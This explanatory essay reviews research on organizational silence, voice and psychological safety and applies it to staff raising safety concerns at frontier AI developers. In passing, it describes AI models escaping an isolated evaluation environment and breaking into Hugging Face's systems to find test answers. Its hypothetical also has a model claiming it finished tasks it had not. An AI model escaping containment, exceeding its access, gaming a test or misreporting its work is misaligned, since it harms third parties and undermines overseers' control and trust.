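# Organizational silence and psychological safety in mission-driven companies, and what they explain about safety dissent at frontier AI developers

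## What silence, voice and psychological safety mean

Organizational silence is a widespread pattern in which employees withhold concerns, information or objections about their organization's work. Management researchers have studied it under that name since about 2000, usually alongside psychological safety. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as objecting, without being punished or humiliated. Much of the early research took place in hospitals, factories and the military. Both ideas are now relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many of their staff joined because they thought the work mattered for the world, and some have come to think that it is dangerous.

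In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI developer has spent three weeks testing a new model before a meeting to approve its release. Most of the results look fine, but in a few runs the model reported that it had finished tasks it had not finished, and she cannot explain why. She has no proof that this matters. At the end of the meeting, her manager asks whether anyone objects. She could describe the odd runs and ask for another week, say that she is satisfied, or say nothing.

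### Silence and voice

Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, who came to the subject while trying to understand harassment in the Canadian military, defined silence as keeping a genuine evaluation of one's situation at work from people who seem able to change it. *Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021) starts from their definition and clarifies what it covers. People with no knowledge or ideas to offer are not silent in this sense, so the definition excludes an engineer who never noticed the odd runs. It includes an engineer who noticed them, worried, and told the meeting "looks good to me", because she agreed aloud while privately disagreeing. She is still silent if she complains to a friend over lunch, unless the friend has some say over the release.

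Employee silence is one person withholding a concern. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken coined the term "organizational silence" in 2000 because they wanted to explain why most employees in many organizations keep quiet. A manager can probably deal with one shy engineer who holds back, but if ten people in the room share her doubt and none mentions it, the cause probably lies in the organization.

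Researchers disagree about whether silence has to be deliberate. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect their staff, uses the word only for people who consciously suppress an opinion. Knoll also includes people who stay silent without deciding to, which can happen because of beliefs they absorbed long before they took the job.

Voice means raising a concern, objection or proposal with someone who could act on it. Morrison's widely used definition, quoted in *Investigating voice in action teams*, adds that voice is informal and discretionary, and that the speaker intends some improvement. That boundary is odd at an AI company, where some people's job is to find problems. Filing test results is routine work for them, and they exercise voice when they go further and tell a meeting that the results ought to delay the release. A related term, issue selling, refers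 to efforts by employees below senior leadership to win leaders' attention and resources for an issue.

Voice and silence are only weakly related, so a person can speak up readily about five problems and hide a sixth. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.15 between the two, where −1 would make them exact opposites. Psychological safety was tied more closely to silence (the safer people felt, the less they withheld), while the belief that one can make a difference was tied more closely to voice. A second study, which followed employees over six months, found the same pattern. The engineer therefore faces two separate obstacles, and a manager who removes her fear may still hear nothing from her if she thinks the release date is fixed anyway.

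### Psychological safety and its neighbours

The usual definition of psychological safety comes from Edmondson (1999), *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. She treats it as a property of a team, one that members mostly take for granted. Her earlier research had found that teams within one hospital differed sharply in how they handled medication errors. A nurse on one team explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager." A nurse on another team reported, "You get put on trial!" Claims about the culture of a whole company therefore deserve some suspicion. An engineer may object freely among her six closest colleagues and stay quiet in a release meeting with people she barely knows.

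Psychological safety overlaps with trust, but trust is narrower. It is one person's expectation that others will act in ways that favor her interests. The engineer can trust her manager completely and still expect her colleagues to react coldly when she objects. A close-knit team can also lack psychological safety. Edmondson points to research in which cohesion made people less willing to challenge one another, as in groupthink, where the wish to agree suppresses doubt.

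People also confuse psychological safety with comfort. *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, summarizes an article by Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey on the common misunderstandings. In a psychologically safe team, people expect to hear hard truths and may find the resulting arguments unpleasant. Leaders should consider what everyone says but need not agree with it. Psychological safety also doesn't protect people from layoffs. So if the company hears the engineer out but releases the model anyway, or cuts her job a year later for lack of money, that alone does not show that her team was unsafe. Outsiders who see only the release or the job cut will have trouble distinguishing these cases from punishment.

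Retaliation is harm done to an employee, openly or subtly, because they raised a concern. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, considers an employer's action "adverse" if it would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Firing and demotion qualify, but so do leaving someone out of important meetings, mocking them, or falsely accusing them of poor performance. In OSHA's example, a worker tells her employer that she has reported a fire hazard, and a few days later she is the only one not allowed to swap shifts. An engineer might instead be left out of the next release meeting, which would be much harder to prove than a dismissal. The laws that OSHA enforces protect only particular activities, and reporting an unexplained test result may not be one of them.

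Whistleblowing covers a narrower range of subjects than voice. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who discloses its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them. The report can be internal, although in everyday use the word suggests a regulator or a journalist. The engineer who mentions her odd runs on Thursday is using voice. If she later discovered that executives had hidden the runs from a regulator, and told the regulator, she would be a whistleblower.

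### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes many of these companies as having begun as idealistic research labs that prized openness and collaboration. They still say their purpose is to benefit humanity as a whole. OpenAI's is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely", which every earlier filing had included. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its purpose is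 to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Frontier AI developers are mission-driven companies, in the sense that a purpose beyond profit is a large part of what attracts and motivates their staff. They are also very large businesses, so the people in a release meeting have both mission-related and commercial reasons to want the model released.

Safety teams find, measure or reduce the risks of their company's models. Some run evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as break into computer systems. Others train models to refuse dangerous requests, and still others watch for misbehavior once a model is in use. OpenAI has a written policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, and an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee review those risks. A worrying result may therefore go through several people, and at each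 step someone can pursue the concern or drop it.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, during one such evaluation of hacking ability, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen AI agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The staff on call faced a decision much like the engineer's, except that they had to decide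 whether to stop a test rather than delay a release.

Money complicates that decision. AI developers pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. The grant vests, meaning that employees come to own it in instalments, commonly over four years, and those who leave early normally give up the rest. Suppose the engineer has a grant of 48,000 shares that vests at 1,000 a month. After 18 months she owns 18,000. If she resigns or loses her job then, she forfeits the other 30,000. Those shares would have been worth about $2.6 million at $88.30, Anthropic's closing share price on November 20, 2026.

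Vested shares can also keep employees financially tied to a company. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and after a stock market listing insiders usually have to wait out a "lock-up" period. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that two days after Anthropic's listing, insiders still had billions of locked-up shares and the price had fallen from its opening $111.50. Until employees can sell, bad news about the company hurts them and their colleagues financially. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly had holdings of $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though this average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

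However, the same labor market gives some people a lot of freedom. Curi reports that top researchers are so scarce that a few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favorable vesting schedules and wide latitude to say what they like online. Executives have good reason to listen to these researchers, but the engineer in the example may not have the same leverage.

### Why a mission could work either way

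A mission can give people more reason to speak up and also make it riskier to do so. The engineer joined to help make powerful AI safe, and a doubtful release is the sort of thing she hoped to prevent. But her colleagues care about the mission too. If they believe the release serves it, they may see her objection as disloyalty, and she could lose her place in work she believes in as well as her salary.

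Hospitals are a useful comparison because their staff also work for a purpose they take seriously. Edmondson's first nurse gave the danger of the drugs as the reason for speaking up. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014), 32 doctors and nurses from Swiss cancer units described a strong duty to protect patients, yet many asked themselves whether the risk to a patient justified the personal consequences of speaking up. They had in mind the patients in front of them, and none mentioned protecting future, unknown patients as a reason to speak up. This is a small sample from another profession, but it is a reason to doubt that a mission on behalf of "humanity" will produce candor, because the people such a mission is meant to protect are mostly future and unknown. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* also cites official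 inquiries which found that professionals with a strong sense of calling frequently stayed silent on critical matters of patient safety.

Some employees of AI developers do voice their concerns openly. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public letter asking the US government to help make a slower pace of development possible, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Curi describes researchers who criticize their employers in public and who say they helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that there is "a lot of debate" inside the company and that this is a good thing. The day before her article appeared, OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling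 sensitive information. Curi took the firings as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent, while the company described the matter as a breach of trust.

So there is plenty of voice, but it is still unclear who uses it, about what, and at what stage. Signing a letter about the pace of a whole industry, alongside a thousand colleagues and with the employer's approval, is different from holding up a single release.

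### The trouble with observing silence

Silence is hard to study because it leaves no record. The minutes of the engineer's meeting would read the same whether she had no doubts or kept them to herself. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, call the first case "unconcerned silence" and argue that researchers must measure whether people were worried before drawing conclusions from their silence. For example, OpenAI's June 27 decision to continue the evaluation would have been the same whether everyone on call judged the activity harmless or someone had misgivings and didn't voice them.

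Each kind of evidence shows part of the problem. Surveys can reach thousands of people and show which attitudes go together, but people who kept quiet at work may also keep quiet about it on a survey. Interviews are better at bringing out reasons, though they depend on memory and on who agrees to talk. Accident inquiries can reconstruct who knew what and when, but only where something went wrong, so they miss the false alarms. Experiments can establish causes, but in artificial situations, while field trials can test a remedy in a real workplace. Noort and colleagues had volunteers face a walk across a plank that looked too weak, and found a consistent mismatch between how people said they had behaved and what observers saw. By their count, 76 percent of academic publications on raising safety concerns rely on self-reports. Resignation statements and open letters come from people who spoke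 up, who can describe colleagues who kept quiet but cannot tell us how many there were.

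## Theories of why people keep concerns to themselves

The best-known explanation of organizational silence begins with senior managers rather than with the employees who keep quiet.

### How managers produce a climate of silence

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken summarize their 2000 model, which starts with managers' fear of negative feedback. Most people dislike criticism, and managers may feel a particular need to avoid looking incompetent, so they avoid criticism, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever gave it. They react worst to criticism from subordinates, because they consider it less accurate than criticism from their own bosses and more threatening to their authority. Many managers also assume, though they rarely say so, that employees mostly look after themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

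These fears and beliefs shape how managers run the company. Managers who think staff are selfish and poorly informed see little point in asking them anything, so they keep decisions at the top and seldom survey employees. When an employee questions a plan, managers assume she feels threatened by the change or has not understood it. When they do want feedback, they ask people who are likely to agree with them.

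Employees work out together what their managers' behavior means, often from thin, second-hand evidence. Suppose someone objects to a policy and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, whether or not the objection affected the decision, and the story spreads until everyone believes that objecting hurts their chances of promotion. A climate of silence exists once employees share the view that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees. The employees they have shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

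Morrison and Milliken expect that silence is most likely in companies with many layers of hierarchy and a top team that has been together for years. They also expect a stronger climate of silence where employees are similar, stay a long time and depend on each other's work, because people who talk to each other a lot tend to settle on the same interpretation. By that logic, a close-knit research lab could become silent faster than a scattered sales force if its managers gave it reason to. Someone applying this model to the engineer's company would ask mainly what happened to the last person who wanted another week and what colleagues believe happened, and less about the engineer's courage.

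Morrison and Milliken cite evidence that silence is common. In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly, and 85 percent of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern at work. Neither figure shows that managers' fears cause the silence.

An open climate does not ensure that everyone speaks up, either. Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck (2026), in *Speaking up, falling silent*, studied a young technology company over six years. It had a candid speak-up climate and staff largely managed themselves, but some roles were much more clearly defined than others. Some occupational groups spoke up far more than others, a divide that closely followed gender, and employees came to share beliefs about whose knowledge counted. This was a qualitative study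 of one company, but it challenges any theory that assigns a single climate to a whole organization. Managers who hear plenty of argument from their researchers may not notice that other staff have stopped speaking up.

### Fear, resignation and protecting others

*Employee silence* (Pinder and Harlos, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of silence, quiescence and acquiescence. A quiescent employee knows that something is wrong and that it could be different, but holds back unhappily, usually out of fear. An acquiescent employee has accepted the situation as normal, hardly thinks about alternatives, and mainly feels resigned.

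Acquiescence is much harder to break than quiescence. According to the summary of *Employee Silence* on Psych Safety, a website that reviews research in the field, a small outside event may be enough to make quiescent people speak, while acquiescent people need a large and public one. Before they speak, they must stop seeing their circumstances as inevitable and pass through the angrier, more uncomfortable state of quiescence. So a workplace where resigned people are getting angry may be closer to candor than it looks. However, Pinder and Harlos had no data, and they were writing about employees who had themselves suffered an injustice. The engineer has suffered none herself and is worried about people outside the company, so it is unclear how far their account applies to her.

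Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, kept fear and resignation as motives for silence and added the wish to protect others. An employee may stay quiet to keep a confidence or out of loyalty to colleagues. The engineer might say nothing because a friend designed the tests and would take the blame for the odd results, or because she thinks a public argument would damage a company whose work she believes in.

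The same motives can also lead people to speak. Someone who says "looks good to me" may be resigned rather than convinced. But speech gives a listener something to interpret, and managers are more likely to misread silence than speech, according to Psych Safety's summary of *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*. They may punish an employee who stayed quiet to protect a colleague, thinking she is lazy, and admire the restraint of an employee who has given up.

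Knoll and colleagues (2021) measured these three motives, plus a selfish one, such as keeping useful knowledge to oneself, among 8,222 people in 33 countries. *Echoes of Silence* (2013) combined two experiments, with 91 and 152 participants, and a survey of 308 full-time workers, and found that people's overall sense of being treated fairly predicted silence. The three studies in *Suffering in Silence* support a feedback loop in which employees with abusive supervisors become afraid, say less to protect themselves, and later report experiencing more abuse. If this is right, silence is a poor way for employees to protect themselves, at least under an abusive supervisor.

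### Fear that leaves no time to think

Theories of why employees stay silent tend to assume that they consider the risks and then decide whether to speak. *Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues, 2009) argues that this describes only some silence, and that what happens depends on how intense the fear is and how long the person has to respond. The table follows Psych Safety's summary of the paper.

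| | Little time to respond | Plenty of time |
|---|---|---|
| **Intense fear** | An automatic freeze, without conscious choice | Fast reliance on a learned rule, such as "it's dangerous" |
| **Mild fear** | Fast reliance on a learned rule | Conscious weighing of costs and benefits, though fear inflates the risks |

The engineer had three weeks to think about her odd runs, but she has only a few seconds to respond when her manager asks for objections. Unless she has already decided to speak, she will probably follow whatever rule she has learned for meetings like this one. Afterwards she may wrongly remember having made a careful decision. After enough of these episodes, staying quiet can become a habit that continues without any new fear, and that looks like resignation to other people even though it began as fear.

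Kish-Gephart and colleagues suggest that people acquire a fear of challenging powerful people easily and lose it slowly, as they do a fear of snakes or heights. In ancestral groups, confronting a dominant individual could lead to injury or death. People also learn the fear from criticism they have received and, probably more often, from stories about others. If this is correct, psychological safety can reduce the fear without removing it, and one bad experience may bring it back. The paper is a theoretical synthesis, and its evolutionary argument in particular is hard to test in workplaces. But the theory offers a plausible explanation for why a manager who has been approachable for years can silence a team by losing his temper once. They also suggest that anger can counteract the fear, although it has to be much stronger than the fear and is risky to show to a boss. Confidence in one's skill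 at speaking up can also help, and people build it through practice.

### What people assume about their colleagues

Employees tend to withhold bad news from their superiors, even when those superiors aren't frightening. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) cite earlier research on employees' reluctance to tell superiors things that might seem threatening. They argue that silence can be sensible for an employee who expects her manager to react badly and then make her job harder, even though the organization loses its chance to correct the error.

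Bad news can get lost on its way up an organization without anyone suppressing it outright, because each person who passes it on softens it slightly, perhaps only out of politeness. An engineer might tell her manager that a few runs looked wrong and she can't explain them. The manager then tells the director that there are some open questions, and the director tells the board that testing went well.

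Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately disagree with a norm but each believes the others accept it. Suppose all ten people in a release meeting have doubts. Each sees nine calm colleagues and concludes that they are better informed and satisfied. Each therefore stays outwardly calm too, which misleads the others.

Morrison and Milliken open their article with a chief executive who wears no clothes and whose staff compliment his taste. This resembles pluralistic ignorance but differs because the staff whisper about it behind closed doors. They know that others have noticed but lack the nerve to say so in public. Pinder and Harlos's military case is a better example of pluralistic ignorance. In their reading, the first published accounts of harassment in the Canadian forces in 1998 led to a wave of further allegations because victims no longer believed they belonged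 to a deviant minority.

People can also stay quiet because they know that others share their concern. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) borrowed the idea from research on emergencies, where a person is less likely to help when other witnesses are present. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school of one of the researchers, the team surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and found that employees were less willing to raise problems they thought were open secrets. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults gave the same result.

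The effect remained after Hussain and colleagues accounted for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. So a team can have psychological safety and still leave an obvious problem unreported. The researchers expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's peers get on well with the manager, since each person can then assume that somebody else will mention the problem. In one of the experiments, people responded to a written scenario, which is weaker evidence than behavior at work, but the agreement between three quite different samples strengthens the finding somewhat.

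These two mechanisms call for different responses. An anonymous poll before the release meeting would help if each person with doubts thought she was the only one. If they all knew about the odd runs and were waiting for someone else to speak up, the poll might only confirm that the problem was common knowledge, and making one named person responsible for raising it would probably help more.

### Groupthink and its weak record

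In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink, in which a close-knit group wants agreement so badly that its members stop examining their decisions. He developed it from American policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, which he contrasted with two decisions he thought the government had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He thought cohesion was the most important cause, and that groupthink was more likely when a group was isolated from outsiders, had a leader who promoted a favorite option, and lacked a methodical procedure. Members then censor themselves, pressure dissenters and imagine that everyone agrees. Some become self-appointed "mindguards" who, according to The Psychologist, shield the group from unwelcome information. The group ends up considering few options and making no plans for failure.

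Groupthink became famous long before researchers had tested it much. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the case studies and 11 laboratory studies, and found the least support for the theory's best-known claim, that cohesion leads to groupthink. Two experiments found that cohesion had no effect. In three other studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of loose ones, contrary to Janis's prediction. A pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. It did find tentative evidence that cohesion does harm in large groups held together by liking for one another rather than by commitment to the task. If this holds up, cohesion based on a shared mission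 may be less harmful than cohesion based on friendship.

Janis's claims about leadership have much stronger support. In four experiments, groups with directive or power-seeking leaders shared less information, considered fewer solutions or censored themselves more. One of them, a 1985 study by Carrie Leana, comes close to showing silence directly. Groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with the choice less than members of other groups did with theirs. Most studies of decision procedures also supported Janis. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten historical decisions, where faulty structures and procedures strongly predicted the search for agreement and cohesion predicted it only weakly.

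A case can also look like groupthink without involving much silence. Clark McCauley re-examined six decisions that seemed to fit the theory. In two, including the Bay of Pigs, members went along in public while privately disagreeing. In the other four, they had come to believe in the decision, so they had no disagreement to withhold, and making it safer to speak would not have helped.

The tests have serious weaknesses of their own. Researchers kept returning to the same handful of disasters, and laboratory groups had little at stake. The questionnaires were also poor. On one commercial index, the scales for individual symptoms had reliabilities from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that a scale's questions measured the same thing perfectly. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, objected that the theory dealt mainly with major fiascoes and proposed a broader model of group problem-solving.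 Esser thought it was too early to accept or discard groupthink. On this evidence, the engineer should worry more about whether her manager opened the meeting by announcing that the model was ready than about how close her team is.

### A simple calculation, and what it leaves out

A small calculation helps to show how a mission could push someone either way. Suppose the engineer speaks if

q × V > c

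where q is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, V is the value she places on that change, and c is the personal cost of speaking. The numbers here are invented, and V and c are in the same arbitrary units.

Suppose an employee thinks that speaking up has a probability q = 0.02 of making a release safe, values a safe release at V = 100, and expects objecting to harm her by c = 3. The expected value of speaking is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than 3, so she stays silent. If she joins a company whose mission makes her care twice as much about a safe release, V rises to 200 and the expected value rises to 4, so she speaks. But the mission may also increase the harm she expects from objecting, and if c doubles to 6, she is silent again.

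More generally, if the mission multiplies V by a and c by b, she speaks only when a/b is greater than c/(qV), which here is 3/2. The mission must multiply the value of a safe release by more than one and a half times as much as it multiplies what she loses by objecting. If it multiplies both equally, she still stays silent, however strongly she feels about the mission.

The group mechanisms fit partly into the same formula. If she wrongly believes that nobody shares her doubts, she will probably underestimate q and overestimate c. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a colleague will raise the problem anyway, with the same effect, her own contribution to q drops from 0.02 to 0.008. With V at 200 and c back at 3, the expected value of speaking up is then 1.6, which is less than c, so she keeps quiet. But this smaller contribution can't fully explain the bystander effect, since Hussain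 and colleagues still found the effect after accounting for whether people thought they would make a difference.

The formula also treats a higher q and a lower c as interchangeable. This is doubtful, because Sherf and colleagues found separate patterns for voice and silence. The formula offers only two choices, but employees can also ask a leading question, talk to the manager privately or look for another job. Albert Hirschman's scheme of exit, voice and loyalty treats leaving as the main alternative to complaint.

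A bigger omission is that people often don't calculate whether to speak up. Kish-Gephart and colleagues thought people might deliberate before whistleblowing or starting a major campaign to win over senior leaders, but not in ordinary moments when fear is high or time is short. A person who stays silent out of habit never estimates q. Others rely on implicit voice theories, which are untested beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. *A Multi-Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* notes that established remedies for silence are based on the assumption that people have deliberated about risk and effectiveness. Making it safer or more effective to speak up will do little for employees who never considered either.

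Silence also does harm, which the formula sets at zero. Morrison and Milliken describe a salesperson who sees every day that customers are unhappy, feels unable to report it, and lives with the strain of acting as if nothing were wrong. Knoll cites a study that followed employees over time and linked silence from fear or resignation to later symptoms of burnout. Someone who took a job because she wanted AI to be safe might also feel that by keeping quiet she is failing to be the person she thought she was. If avoiding that feeling is worth 1.5 units to her, she gains 3.5 from speaking instead of the original 2, which is more than the 3 she loses. She would then speak even though she thinks the release is no more likely to be delayed. Identity can also discourage her from speaking, if being a loyal member of the company is central to how she sees herself. But according to the normative conflict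 model, strongly committed members will sometimes dissent because they care about the group.

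## What surveys show about psychological safety and speaking up

Most evidence on psychological safety comes from questionnaires, which usually use or adapt seven statements that Edmondson wrote for her 1999 study.

### From seven answers to a team score

Employees rate how accurately each statement describes their team, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). Some statements are positive, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." For negative ones, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," researchers subtract the answer from 8 so that a higher score always means more safety. Only one of the seven statements is directly about raising problems. The rest are about things like whether it is hard to ask teammates for help and whether teammates value one another's skills. The engineer's team could therefore score well because its members are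 helpful and respectful, even if none would want to hold up a release.

To get a team's score, researchers average each person's seven answers and then average across the team. This can hide differences between members. If all five members of a team score 5, the team scores 5. If three members score 7 and the other two score 2, the team also scores 5, but two of its members are probably afraid to object.

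Researchers therefore check whether teammates agree before they treat the average as a fact about the team. Edmondson used a statistic that is near 0 when teammates' answers are no more alike than those of people on different teams, and 1 when teammates agree perfectly. It was 0.39 for psychological safety, compared with 0.03 for how motivated people felt, which is more personal. So psychological safety does vary from team to team, but roughly 60 percent of the variation in answers was among people on the same team, although some of that is noise in the questionnaire. A good team average is thus only weak evidence about any one member, and a good company average is even weaker evidence.

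### Teams that talk about their mistakes

Edmondson's interest in the subject grew out of a surprising result. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units in two urban teaching hospitals, expecting those with better leadership to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports, while 159 of the 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74. So did units that rated their own performance and relationships more highly.

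Edmondson explained that the number of recorded errors depends on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 16, while another makes 30 and reports 6. The first unit is safer, even though its record looks far worse.

Several details support her explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. However, a direct survey measure of willingness to report correlated at only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant with so few units. Edmondson also acknowledged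 that she could not tell from her data whether the open units made fewer errors.

An AI developer's internal records are ambiguous in the same way. If one lab logs forty concerns about a model and another logs four, the first may have a more dangerous model or more candid staff. The teams that most need to improve may also be the least likely to report problems.

For Edmondson's 1999 study, 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees completed a survey. She wanted to know whether psychological safety was associated with "learning behavior", which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions aloud. She also asked 150 managers outside the teams to rate the teams whose work they received, and 135 did.

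Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with learning behavior when team members rated both. The correlation fell to 0.60 when outside managers rated learning behavior, and psychological safety had a correlation of 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance. The managers' ratings are better evidence because a cheerful team might rate itself highly on everything. Psychological safety no longer significantly predicted performance once Edmondson accounted for learning behavior, which is consistent with safety improving performance by helping teams learn.

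Her interviews show more clearly what low psychological safety looks like. One product development team struggled with an assignment that clearly served the company's own needs rather than its customers'. A member recalled that some colleagues wanted to carry it out without question because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped." Edmondson thought teams like this can get stuck because members keep their worries about the team private and so withhold ideas that might improve it. Teams that learned well, by contrast, sometimes overcame shortages of staff and time.

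### What people keep from their bosses

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 working MBA students and found that 85 percent had kept a concern from a boss. That figure includes anyone who had felt unable to raise an important issue even once in several years. The students' answers about what they usually did are more informative. About half generally felt comfortable speaking up in their current organization, 23 percent said they definitely did not, and 27 percent could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. Most of this last group could discuss their own tasks but not broader concerns about the organization. By analogy, the engineer might be comfortable discussing her odd runs as a testing problem but still feel unable to ask whether the company should release the model.

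People most often avoided talking about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). A fifth had kept quiet about a question of ethics or fairness. A man at a nonprofit said that when there were holes in the research process, "we generally don't say anything to the directors."

Employees who kept quiet more often feared social consequences than formal punishment. Thirty percent were afraid of getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5 percent of damaging relationships, and 22.5 percent of retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion. A quarter thought that speaking up would be futile. One consultant said she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label can do lasting damage. Coworkers hear a supposed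 troublemaker's questions as attacks and leave her out of discussions. She then has trouble getting the information and help she needs, and her work suffers. A rule against firing people who raise concerns would do little to prevent this.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that coworkers knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. They did not think they were alone, so their silence looks more like the bystander effect than pluralistic ignorance. But all the interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university who knew the study was about speaking up to superiors. The percentages are useful for comparing reasons and topics within this group, but they are not a reliable measure of how common silence is elsewhere.

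### How strongly safety and voice go together

Managers can influence whether people speak up, though perhaps less than they hope. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain, and separately followed 223 shift managers for ten months. They compared openness, meaning behavior that explicitly welcomes input, with transformational leadership, which roughly means inspiring people to pursue a shared vision. Both were associated with more speaking up among the restaurant crews. Among the shift managers, only openness still predicted speaking up after Detert and Burris accounted for how much each person had done so before. They suggest that some inspiring leadership behavior can feel "both empowering and confining." A leader who explains well why the mission matters may therefore still need to show that objections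 are welcome, beyond having an open-door policy on paper.

Psychological safety explained part of the link between managers' openness and employees' voice among the crews, and all of it among the shift managers. Employees seemed to speak up more to open managers largely because they felt safer. The link between openness and voice was stronger for shift managers with better performance ratings, so a manager's openness may do less for an employee who already feels insecure about her work.

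These effects were modest. Leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in voice among the crews and 2 percent among the shift managers. Detert and Burris suspect that the effect is larger in other industries, because a cook who is unhappy with a manager can easily find similar work at another restaurant. They expect openness to matter more where people cannot easily leave or have skills useful mainly to one company. An engineer with many unvested shares is closer to that situation than a cook is, though a researcher with offers from several labs may not be.

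Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) provide the most useful overall estimate in *Psychological Safety*. They pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They adjusted the correlations upward to allow for imprecise questionnaires, raising the one for voice from 0.27 to 0.31. The table gives their adjusted correlations between psychological safety and several outcomes.

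| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.31 | Not estimated |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Learning behavior | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.31 means that people who feel safer tend to speak up more, but with many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve, about 40 of every 100 people who feel safer than average will speak up less than average. The estimate also rests on only eight samples. Frazier and colleagues had too few studies to estimate the relationship for groups, so their analysis doesn't show whether safer teams raise more concerns, even though Edmondson defined psychological safety as a property of teams.

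Psychological safety has a weaker link to voice than to sharing information or learning, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that voice depends on more than feeling safe. An employee can share a test result because a colleague needs it, but she has less reason to propose a delay if she expects the company to ignore her.

### Speaking up often and still holding back

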